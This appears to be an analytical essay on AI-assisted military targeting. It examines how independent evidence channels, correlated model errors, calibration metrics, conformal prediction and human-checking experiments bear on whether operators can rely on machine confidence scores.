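In a test of the measures, 421 people guessed house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of a little over 14 percent. One had more to add because it used two facts about each house that the experimenters had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. It reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other model. The gap widened, with reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points, when the screen also highlighted where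 the model had information that people lacked.

The first difference is small, and the experimenters deliberately built in the extra information, so the experiment is mostly a proof of concept. Still, it suggests that two equally accurate aids can differ in usefulness, and that people may get little from the better one unless they can see what is new in it. In data on deepfake videos that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, the AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the available information value, but the decisions of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30 percent.

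### What each channel shares with the machine

When a vision model nominates a target from a satellite image, the channels can be roughly ranked by how much they share with the machine, from most to least.

| Channel | What it shares with the machine | What it could catch | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model on the same image | The pixels and probably much of the training data | An oddity of one model | Most things that mislead models in general |
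| The same image viewed by eye | The pixels, angle and time | A misread shape or shadow | A good decoy or an out-of-date image |
| A second type of sensor | Sometimes the angle and time | A decoy with no engine heat | A real truck with a civilian load |
| Intercepted communications | Little, if the software has not already used them | Who is using the vehicle | A call matched to the wrong vehicle |
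| A report from the ground | Little, if the nomination did not prompt it | The load, the driver or a recent change | A lie, a rumor or the wrong truck |

The order is only a guide. A ground report from yesterday may be worth less than a good infrared picture from a minute ago, and an independent source is no use if it is unreliable.

Checking the same image by eye adds more than one might expect, because people and machines tend to misread different pictures. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared them using error consistency, which is 0 when two observers get the same pictures right and wrong no more often than their accuracy would predict, and 1 when they always do. The convolutional networks in the study, a common type of vision model, made very similar errors to one another whatever their design, but their overlap with human errors was little above chance. In *LAION-C* (2025), which tested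 newer models on unusual images, error consistency between people and machines ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

Guo and colleagues found similar results in hospital data. With blood tests as the standard, radiologists' reports on chest X-rays added information to five AI models' predictions, and the predictions added information to the reports. The radiologists may have known things about the patients that the X-rays didn't show, so some of the information their reports added may not have come from the images.

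Neither image study tested trained analysts on overhead views of vehicles. Checking an image by eye also doesn't help when the image is misleading or out of date. An analyst who has already seen the machine's box may find it hard to judge the image independently.

A second sensor that works on a different physical principle has different weaknesses from the first. Missile-warning staff, for example, look for the same launch on both satellites and radar. But the second sensor has to be able to detect the fact in question. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) points out that a colored marking, such as a red cross on a roof, may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor. Infrared could confirm that a vehicle is real and its engine is warm without showing the marking that makes it illegal to attack.

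A second sensor can provide independent evidence on one question but little or none on another. If radar and infrared both report a truck, their agreement has a high likelihood ratio for the object being a truck, but a ratio close to 1 for it carrying rockets rather than flour.

Intercepts and ground reports can bear directly on a target's status, but their typical weakness is the link between the report and the object. An accurate intercept may be about a different vehicle from the one being targeted. Devitt and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, most of which came from human error. When forces mistook civilians for combatants, it was often because someone had tied intelligence to the wrong place or person, or had read hostile intent into ordinary behavior.

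Independence also depends on how the question is put to the source. If a headquarters asks a scout to confirm the launcher at a certain crossroads, the scout knows what answer it expects. Asking the scout to describe whatever is at the crossroads would keep more of the report's value. Intercepts have the same problem. An analyst who searches for calls near a nominated vehicle will probably find some, and an ambiguous call may sound hostile to someone who already believes the vehicle is a launcher.

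### A second model as the checker

The easiest second source to add is another AI model, which can check thousands of nominations without a drone or a scout. The best measurements of how much this helps come from language models, so they apply most directly to the software that summarizes detections and answers commanders' questions. They are weaker evidence about the vision models that draw Maven's boxes, although the convolutional networks in *Beyond accuracy* also made similar mistakes to one another.

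*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that although better models make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones are harder for another good model to catch.

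Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade others. It overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. If a force used one model to score another's target nominations, the scores could overstate accuracy for the same reason.

Choosing a model from a different developer is the obvious remedy, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it. They use a standard formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim. If their false-alarm rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

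False agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In the worked example, the two sources have false-alarm rates of 5 and 10 percent. If their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless object 0.5 percent of the time, or about 4.5 times among 900 harmless objects. If their errors are not independent, the rate could be as high as 5 percent, or 45 shared false alarms. The example has 36, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 between the two sources' false alarms.

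Across 15 models, one method found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the worked example, that difference would reduce shared false alarms from about 26 to 20 if both models' accuracy stayed the same. In the experiments, accuracy varied widely and the benefit nearly disappeared. Different-family pairs wrongly agreed on 8.9 percent of false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for same-family pairs, and with another method they did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A force choosing a second model should probably care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

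Adding more models doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The number of effective votes is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges had about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 percent for nine equally accurate independent judges.

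Even the average correlation between pairs of models can make a group look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group fails on the same question, since a system that picks one of their answers must then fail too. All 67 models failed on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so its exact size is uncertain. Models have since become much better at mathematics, but the risk of judging a group by its pairs does not depend on how hard the problems were.

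Disagreement among models may be more useful than their majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Nobody could tell from the votes which model that was, but a staff that checked other evidence whenever any model disagreed would have had a warning on nearly every question the majority got wrong. It would also have made many extra checks on questions where the disagreeing model was wrong.

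Researchers can also find some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses errors where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is how a confident misidentification would normally look. Gorbett and colleagues also trained software to detect shared errors from the models' internal activity. It worked fairly well on familiar material but much less well on new datasets, so it may work poorly in a war where the enemy keeps changing its equipment and tactics.

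### One report that returns as several

Circular reporting is the extreme form of shared error, and intelligence agencies knew about it long before they had AI. It occurs when one piece of information reaches a reader by several routes and looks like several independent reports. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, more than one Western service circulated claims that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, and much of the apparent agreement came from forged documents.

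A copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is equally likely to appear whether the original was right or wrong. In the worked example, a flag copied into two other reports is still right 68 percent of the time. An operator who mistook each copy for an independent source as reliable as the one in the example would calculate a 99.4 percent chance that the flag is right.

Targeting software creates new ways for one source to be mistaken for several. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery for the American government, runs the part of Maven that interprets images. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page about its programs, lists among Maven's achievements sharing data, models and detections with partners for use in their own tools. Sharing has obvious benefits, but a single detection could then appear as a box on one map, an entry in another command's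 database and a sentence in a written summary. A language model given all three might describe the target as confirmed by multiple sources.

The agency puts a border reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around products that no person has touched, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. The label, which software fills in automatically, shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or did both. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said it was important for commanders and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions.

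Such a label tells readers that nobody has checked the product, but they can't tell from it alone whether two products depend on the same detection. To find out, they need to trace each product to its origin. American intelligence rules partly support this. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets rules for citing sources in finished reports. ODNI's *ICD 208* calls for sourcing that lets readers find and retrieve the underlying material, though without exhaustive lists. Federal News Network reports that newer standards for open-source intelligence also cover how officers should cite generative AI and classification models. However, a detection on a live map may not count as a finished report, and an operator with about a minute for each decision will not retrieve many sources.

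Software could do some of the tracing instead. Devitt and colleagues recommend a method called TIDY, which groups sources that are likely to give similar reports because they share, for example, an organization, nationality or location. It then samples from the different groups, so that a hundred similar reports from one group don't outweigh a single report from another. It also gives less weight to sources with poor records and updates the groups when the truth becomes known. A targeting system could group reports by the image and model behind them, and count three products from one detection as a single source.

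The same records would matter when a source turns out to be bad. The CIA withdrew more than 100 reports that rested on a single Iraqi informant, known as Curveball, after it concluded that he was unreliable. If a force discovered that a version of its vision model mistook irrigation pumps for launchers, it would have to find every nomination, database entry and summary that used those detections. The public details about the label do not mention a model version or an image number, and without that information nobody could be sure of having found every affected item.

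## Can a well-designed uncertainty output do the same work?

The best argument for relying on machine outputs comes from decision theory. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states it for an ideal decision-maker, who always picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a commander considers a wrongful strike 19 times as bad as a missed target. Striking then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance that the target is lawful is above 95 percent. The satellite image matters only because it changes that chance, so if the machine has already calculated the correct chance given the image, looking at the image won't change an ideal commander's choice.

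In symbols, an action *a* taken on inputs *x* has this expected loss:

Expected loss = Σ *L*(*a*, *s*) × *p*(*s* | *x*)

The sum runs over the possible states *s* of the target. *L* is the loss from taking the action in that state, and *p* is the probability of the state given the inputs. Because the inputs affect the sum only through the probabilities, anyone who has the right probabilities doesn't need the inputs. The law of armed conflict doesn't reduce to a ratio of losses, but the argument works for any rule that depends only on how likely the target is to be lawful.

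In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to show that an ideal decision-maker who already has a model's inputs gains nothing from anything calculated from them. An ideal analyst with the raw imagery would therefore gain nothing from the model's label, its confidence or a map of the pixels that influenced the label. But real analysts can't extract everything from an image in a minute, which is why armed forces use models. This limit also makes the raw image a weaker check than it first seems.

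Other evidence can therefore help only if the machine's probability is wrong given its inputs or the operator has information that was not among them. Where neither is true, Hullman and colleagues expect full automation to produce the best decisions, and they suggest that organizations might keep a person involved for reasons such as liability. This is a problem for anyone who uses the argument to defend the operator's approval as a real judgment, because the operator would then contribute only a view on how much risk to accept, which a commander could settle once for every target.

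A force could test whether its analysts know more than the machine in much the same way as it would measure what a second source adds. Guo, Ustun and Hullman check whether the decisions people made on their own add any value to the machine's inputs. The test is only approximate for images, because researchers have to simplify them before they can estimate that value.

### Measuring whether confidence is right

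No real model reports the correct probability in every case. Image classifiers usually produce scores that add up to 1 but need not match how often the classifier is right. Developers correct the scores using labeled cases that they kept out of training. A common method is temperature scaling, in which they adjust a single number that makes all the scores more or less extreme.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort predictions into bins by stated confidence. In each bin they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right, then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. According to Hullman and colleagues, a low ECE puts a loose upper limit on how much a decision-maker can lose by taking the stated confidence at face value. That limit doesn't cover what the decision-maker loses because the scores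 contain too little information.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, note that ECE also depends on where testers draw the bins, and prefer the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its true belief. Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect ranking.

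The earlier example of ten truck nominations, one of them mistaken, shows why the choice of measure matters.

| Output | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 90 percent | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Eight at 100 percent, two at 50 percent | 0 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't distinguish between the two outputs, so a force that chose software based on ECE could easily buy the less useful one.

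### Sets, warnings and refusals

Conformal prediction gives the operator a set of possible labels instead of a single label. Developers choose an error rate, say 10 percent, and take, say, 99 labeled images that the model did not train on. They score how badly the model did on each image, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave the true label. They then find the 90th smallest score. In general, for *n* images and an error rate of *α*, they take the score at position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

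Suppose that score is 0.80. For each new image, the software keeps every label the model gives a probability of at least 20 percent. If the model gives a vehicle probabilities of 70 percent for launcher, 25 percent for fuel truck and 5 percent for crane, the software returns the set "launcher or fuel truck".

The method's appeal is its guarantee that the sets will contain the true label at least 90 percent of the time, however bad the model is, though a bad model will produce large sets. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the old images and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024), which applies the method to images taken in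 many narrow bands of light, also says that the guarantee holds only under exchangeability.

Coverage is also an average over cases. If the sets contain the true label for 855 of 900 desert images but only 45 of 100 forest images, overall coverage is 90 percent, but an operator in the forest gets a set containing the true label only 45 percent of the time. Hullman and colleagues report that even researchers sometimes misread the guarantee as applying to the individual case. No method can guarantee coverage for each case without assumptions about the data. Developers can aim for coverage within chosen groups, such as terrain types, but this requires more labeled images. *Self-supervised conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification in Poisson imaging problems* (2025) points out that reliable labels are hard to get in imaging, because the purpose of imaging is to find the truth behind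 the measurements.

A set also doesn't rank its members. "Launcher or fuel truck" looks the same whether the model gave the launcher 70% and the truck 25%, or 50% and 45%. An unranked set suits a commander who plans for the worst case and refuses any target whose set includes a protected object. For anyone else, the probabilities are more useful, as long as they are accurate.

A warning of unfamiliar input comes from a separate check of whether a new image resembles the model's training images. A simple version measures brightness or blur before the model runs. Others compare the model's internal representation of the new image with those of training images. These warnings can catch a strange camera angle or a sandstorm, but they can't detect that a building in a clear, ordinary photograph has since become a clinic.

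Finally, the machine can abstain. Hullman and colleagues treat this as another possible action with its own drawbacks, such as the delay while someone gathers evidence. Abstention makes sense when the evidence is likely to be worth the delay. There is some sign that models are more often right when they choose to answer than when they are forced to. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had six leading models answer questions from a folder of financial documents full of irrelevant material. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was right 88 percent of the time when it answered before its search budget ran out, and 44 percent of the time when it had to answer because the budget had run out. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the figures were 87 and 72 percent. Sánchez found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how software graded the answers, so the exact figures may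 be off.

But a refusal isn't always a sign of doubt. In ConfidenceBench, most refusals came on questions about the wording of well-known books, and most of those refusals were about copyright. A refusal also returns the case to a person, who then needs other evidence to look at. A force that relies on abstention therefore still has to maintain sources of that evidence, though it may need them for fewer targets.

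### A thousand buildings at 90 percent

Suppose a machine scores 1,000 buildings at 90 percent likely to be military, and 900 of them are, so the score is perfectly calibrated. But 100 of the buildings changed use recently, and only 20 of those are military. Of the 900 that didn't change, 880 are military, or 97.8 percent. The machine's inputs don't show which buildings changed, so it gives both groups the same score.

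A commander who accepts anything above 85 percent will approve all 1,000 and hit 100 civilian buildings, 80 of them in the group that changed. A commander who requires 95 percent will reject all 1,000 and give up 900 real targets. If a fresh photograph of each building shows whether its use has changed, the permissive commander can drop the changed buildings, which spares 80 civilian buildings but also 20 military ones. The cautious commander can approve the 900 unchanged buildings, which now meet the 95 percent standard, although 20 of them are civilian. Both do better, even though the original score was well calibrated.

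A model given the photographs and trained to use them would also do better. It would output 97.8 percent for one group and 20 percent for the other, and its Brier score would improve from 0.09 to about 0.036. The example therefore supports using fresh evidence more strongly than it supports showing that evidence to a person. At 72 seconds per building, one person would need 20 hours to go through the photographs, while software might need minutes. The person's advantage is recognizing a change that no developer anticipated, such as market stalls in a barracks yard.

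Developers can fix part of the problem without new photographs. Multicalibration requires a score to be accurate within many groups as well as overall. If the database records when someone last checked each building, developers can calibrate old and recent entries separately, and the old ones will probably get lower scores. But they can do this only for groups they can identify from the machine's inputs. Among buildings with equally old records, the scores still can't show which have changed.

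### When the operator has private information

The argument from decision theory assumed an operator with no other evidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that an operator who does have other evidence cannot always simply combine it with a calibrated score, even if the score is exactly the right probability given the machine's inputs.

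They assume that a rational user who would approve at given levels of the machine's confidence and their own would also approve if either were higher. They prove that in infinitely many situations no policy that follows this rule is optimal, even though the machine is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is informative.

Suppose a machine and an operator assess the same 200 possible missile launchers, some of which are decoys. Real launchers under camouflage tend to be identified by only one of them, while both often mistake decoys parked in the open for real launchers. The numbers of real launchers might be as follows.

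| | Operator's confidence low | Operator's confidence high |
|---|---|---|
| Machine at 60 percent | 15 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Machine at 80 percent | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

The machine is perfectly calibrated: 60 of the 100 vehicles it rates at 60 percent are real, as are 80 of the 100 it rates at 80 percent. The operator's confidence is also informative, because 60 percent of the low-confidence vehicles and 80 percent of the high-confidence ones are real. If the commander wants at least an 80 percent chance that a vehicle is real, the operator should approve when exactly one of the two is confident and refuse when both are, since only 70 percent of the vehicles in that last group are real. Few people would think of that policy. An operator who follows the natural rule that more confidence favors approval must either approve the 70 percent group too or refuse all 200 vehicles.

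The remedy is to calibrate the machine separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the screen would show 30, 90, 90 and 70 percent in the four cells, and the operator could safely rely on the number. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call these scores human-aligned, and prove that they allow a user who trusts higher numbers more to get close to the best possible result.

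For this to work, operators would have to record their own confidence before seeing the machine's, and the force would need enough cases with known outcomes at each confidence level. The remedy also depends on operators having private evidence, because their judgment is an input to the score. It makes good use of operators' independent access to evidence but can't replace that access.

The experimental support is modest. In data on four tasks, people who saw a classifier's confidence outperformed the classifier alone on only one, recognizing American cities in photographs. That task also had the fewest conflicts like the one in the table. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then ran a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and a computer's estimate of the chance that a card drawn from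 the pile was red, and then bet on its color. In three groups the estimate was perfectly calibrated, and the experimenters biased the visible cards differently in each. Players whose first guess was wrong corrected it at least 15 percentage points less often in the group where the bias put their own confidence most at odds with the computer's. Realigning the computer's confidence improved results by only about two points. Experiments on operators could test whether trained staff would do better.

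All of this supposes that testers know how good the machine is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person can safely gain from an AI system whose quality is uncertain, as it would be at the start of a war. If its quality is known, any new information in its output is useful. If not, a person estimating a quantity can be sure of a gain only when:

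*γ* < *δ* × *v*

Here *δ* is the weakest relationship the person is willing to assume between the AI's signal and the truth, *γ* is the most the AI's errors might vary together with the person's, and *v* is the share of the variation in the person's signal that is error. If *v* is a fifth, the condition requires *γ* to be less than a fifth of *δ*. The condition always holds when the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. It allows the least shared error when *v* is small, as it is for a skilled operator.

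In the forecasting and social-science data that Byun and Wilder examined, people and language models tended to err in the same direction. Asking the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced this shared error but didn't reliably remove it. For targeting, the result suggests that independent evidence matters most in conditions where nobody has yet tested the machine.

### When conditions change

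A US Air Force test shows how badly a confidence score can fail in new conditions. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official, described the test in December 2021, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The Air Force first gave an experimental target recognition program data from a sensor used to find a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor used to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. With the second sensor, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. An operator who trusted that figure would have expected 10 mistakes in 100 nominations, when about 75 would have been wrong.

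Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The program is five years old, and the public account omits the number of images and how the program calculated its confidence, so the test can't show how current systems would perform. It does illustrate how calibration based on past cases can fail when a new angle produces cases unlike them. A warning of unfamiliar input might have caught this particular change.

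Wars produce many such changes. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, mention fog, camouflage and a move from desert to jungle. They argue that a prototype can pass a field demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, but they offer no test results of their own. Recalibrating on recent cases would help, but it takes time, and the force has to find out what the new targets really were.

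Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general, favors limiting AI to narrow uses in which people still have a good intuition of what the results should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. That intuition is a form of private information. It could well have made someone suspicious of the overhead missiles, but it is less likely to help with one doubtful truck among thousands.

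### The stated confidence of current models

Language models can state their confidence, and the best do this fairly well on some tests. ConfidenceBench gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing at random and reporting 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. The human comparison is weak because it relies on one volunteer who had a minute per question, but the result is some evidence that at least some language models can report uncertainty.

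Models that state the same confidence can still differ in accuracy. Sánchez also tested models on reading values from pictures of charts. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 and was right 97.1 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8 and was right 84.3 percent of the time. A screen that displayed "98 percent" without the model's record on that kind of task would mislead operators whose model was overconfident.

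Poor images cause a more serious failure, at least in small models that can run without a network connection. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) had two such models identify the dishes in 100 photographs, choosing from four possible answers for each. When Ferdous severely darkened the photographs, the accuracy of one model, Qwen2-VL, fell from 99 percent to 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing, but its stated confidence stayed near 87 percent.

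Ferdous also calculated an internal score from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. With most other kinds of damage, this score separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC above 0.9, while the stated confidence was often no better than chance. In severe darkness the internal score's AUROC fell to 0.62, and temperature scaling raised the calibration error from 0.65 to 0.76. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs. The study used pictures of food and models that are tiny by current standards, but drones routinely operate at night and in bad weather.

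Training a model to be better calibrated may not solve this. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a way to train a vision-language model to report its confidence in what it saw separately from its confidence in its reasoning. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models trained this way. One had an expected calibration error of only 0.081. But when the researchers replaced a model's written description of an image with a different one, its confidence hardly changed in 82 to 90 percent of cases, compared with about 40 percent before the calibration training. When they hid all of the model's written reasoning from it, its confidence went up.

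A model could get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each type of question, without checking whether it has read this image correctly. Yang and colleagues think this happens. If so, the operator gets a confidence score that is accurate on average but gives little information about the case at hand, as with the 1,000 buildings. Their tests used small models and mostly mathematical problems, so it is unclear how far the result extends to larger models or to targeting.

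Confidence estimates can be useful for ranking even when they are far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry and estimate its chance of solving each one. On the 87 problems that turned out to be suitable, its average estimate was 62 percent, but it solved only nine, or 10 percent. Those nine included four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75 percent chance, and five of the other 70. An operations room could use scores like these to decide which nominations to check first, but not to decide which ones can go unchecked.

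### What no score covers

A score depends on records that can go out of date. Suppose that 1 percent of the buildings in a city change use each month. A building recorded as a barracks five years ago then has only about a 55 percent chance of having kept the same use throughout. A machine could allow for this if it had the date of the record and the rate of change. But in a war, when people flee and armies move into schools and hospitals, nobody may know the rate. Human-built target lists, such as those that former officials blamed for the Minab strike, can go out of date in the same way.

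Khaitan and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when the model listed five mathematical problems as open that other mathematicians had already solved in published work. Sánchez argues that a person who signs off a target list should rely more on what he calls receipts, which trace each claim to its source document, than on stated confidence. A dated receipt would at least show an operator that the entry is five years old, but someone would still have to look to find out what the building is now.

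A score also measures only what developers designed the machine to assess. If a classifier's labels are launcher, fuel truck and crane, its probabilities add up to 100 percent across those three even when the vehicle is an ambulance. A conformal set built from those labels can't contain "ambulance" either. Similarly, a model might give the probability that an object is a truck when the operator needs the probability that it is a lawful target, or assess a building but not the people in its yard.

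Models can report uncertainty well when someone asks the relevant question. ConfidenceBench included questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models tended to report 25 percent confidence, which is correct for a guess among four options. They guessed right more often than that, so if anything they were too cautious. Developers could add questions about recent changes and nearby civilians to a targeting system, and the system might often answer "unknown". But they can't add questions they haven't thought of, so an operator watching live video has an advantage in situations they didn't anticipate.

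Deception is even harder to handle because the enemy chooses the inputs. Suppose that in tests, 95 of every 100 objects that a model scored at 95 percent were launchers and five were decoys. If an enemy learns what the model responds to and builds 90 more decoys that get the same score, half of the objects at that score will be decoys, but the screen will still show 95 percent. The enemy is deliberately breaking exchangeability, so developers can't treat the change as accidental and correct for it with last month's data.

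Evidence from a separate channel makes this kind of deception harder but not impossible, since the enemy has to supply engine heat, radio traffic and tire tracks as well as a convincing shape. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, German commanders had several channels that looked independent, but the Allies were feeding false evidence into all of them. They used dummy equipment, false radio messages and double agents to persuade the Germans that the main attack would come at Calais.

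## Do people decide better with more evidence or with better machine outputs?

An ideal decision-maker can only gain from fresh evidence or a better probability, but real operators may ignore the evidence or misread the probability, so experiments are needed to show which helps them more. In the closest test, which comes from medicine, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays and varied two kinds of help separately. One was evidence the AI never had, the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The other was an uncertainty output, the AI's probability for each disease, calculated from the X-ray alone.

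A patient's history can help a doctor interpret an unclear image. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus more likely. Similarly, an intercepted call about a truck's load could help an operator identify what the truck in an image is carrying.

The cases came from 324 past patients. Radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with the patient's history, some with the AI's probabilities and some with both. They estimated the chance of each disease, and Agarwal and colleagues measured how far those estimates were from the assessment of five experienced chest specialists.

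Seeing the history reduced the average distance by 4.0 percent. Seeing the AI's probabilities produced no significant improvement, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Their estimates moved 18.3 percent closer to the AI's, but the advice helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure, and these effects canceled out. In the model that best fitted their behavior, radiologists gave their own judgment a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, where 1 would be full weight. They also combined the two as if they were independent, an error called correlation neglect.

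Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case. For one disease, if missing it is harmful enough, the best policy gives about half the cases to radiologists and the rest to the AI. The radiologists judge most of their cases without seeing the AI's probability. If they reasoned ideally, the policy would show it to them far more often. A military force that followed this approach would have analysts judge some target nominations without seeing the machine's score.

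The experiment favors extra evidence over machine outputs, but the benefit of the patient history was small. Some of that benefit may be agreement between people with the same information, because the specialists who set the standard had read the same histories. The AI dates from 2019, and nobody varied its quality, so the results show what people do with an ordinary output rather than an excellent one. All the radiologists had the X-ray, so none had to rely on the machine's output alone. They took 2.8 minutes per patient on average, more than twice the 72 seconds per decision that the Army's goal would allow a staff of 20.

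### Do people look when they can?

The radiologists already had the extra evidence on the screen, but an operator often has to go and get it. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), students ran a simulated quality-control line while a second task took some of their attention. An alarm flagged containers that might be faulty. The share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10 to 90 percent, depending on the group.

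In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them, while 16 of the 21 with more accurate alarms obeyed nearly all of them. Both policies make sense for people who know only how often the alarm is right, but neither helps them tell a true alarm from a false one.

In the second experiment, 80 other students could open an image that always showed the container's true state. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on the other task. Checking became the most common response in every group except the one with the best alarms. In the groups where most alarms were false, no student ignored nearly all of them. In further experiments, this benefit remained when a check took more effort, but a heavier workload affected it.

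So people will often check when they can, even when they lose something by doing so. But an infallible answer in eight seconds is far better than most operators could hope for.

People can also look at evidence without taking it in. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid diagnosed faults for 42 of them, correctly at first and then wrongly. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

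Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis. A force that logged whether its operators had opened the drone feed would record operators who behaved like those 11 as having checked.

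The students also became more selective as they gained experience with the aid. On average they kept opening about 93 percent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, but looked less and less at those that were useful but not necessary. This is efficient when the designers know which readings matter. But in targeting, a sign that a building's use has changed may be in a source that no checklist includes.

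### Does a better machine make people check less?

In the alarm experiments, it did. Manzey and colleagues found that checking dropped sharply when 90 percent of alarms were right. The table compares how often students made the correct decision about an alarm with the best they could have done by treating every alarm alike. (The middle group is missing because its exact score is not in the text.)

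| Alarms that were right | Best score without checking | Students' score when they could check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 98 percent |
| 30 percent | 70 percent | 95 percent |
| 70 percent | 70 percent | 82 percent |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 87 percent |

The students with the best alarms made more mistakes than those with the worst ones, and would have done slightly better by obeying every alarm. They probably lost points by not responding to some true alarms within five seconds, after which the container passed automatically. With only 16 students in each group, the small differences may be due to chance, but the decline in checking was clear.

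A decline in checking doesn't always make a better machine more dangerous. Wrong approvals depend on two rates:

Wrong approvals = machine's error rate × share of its errors that the operator misses

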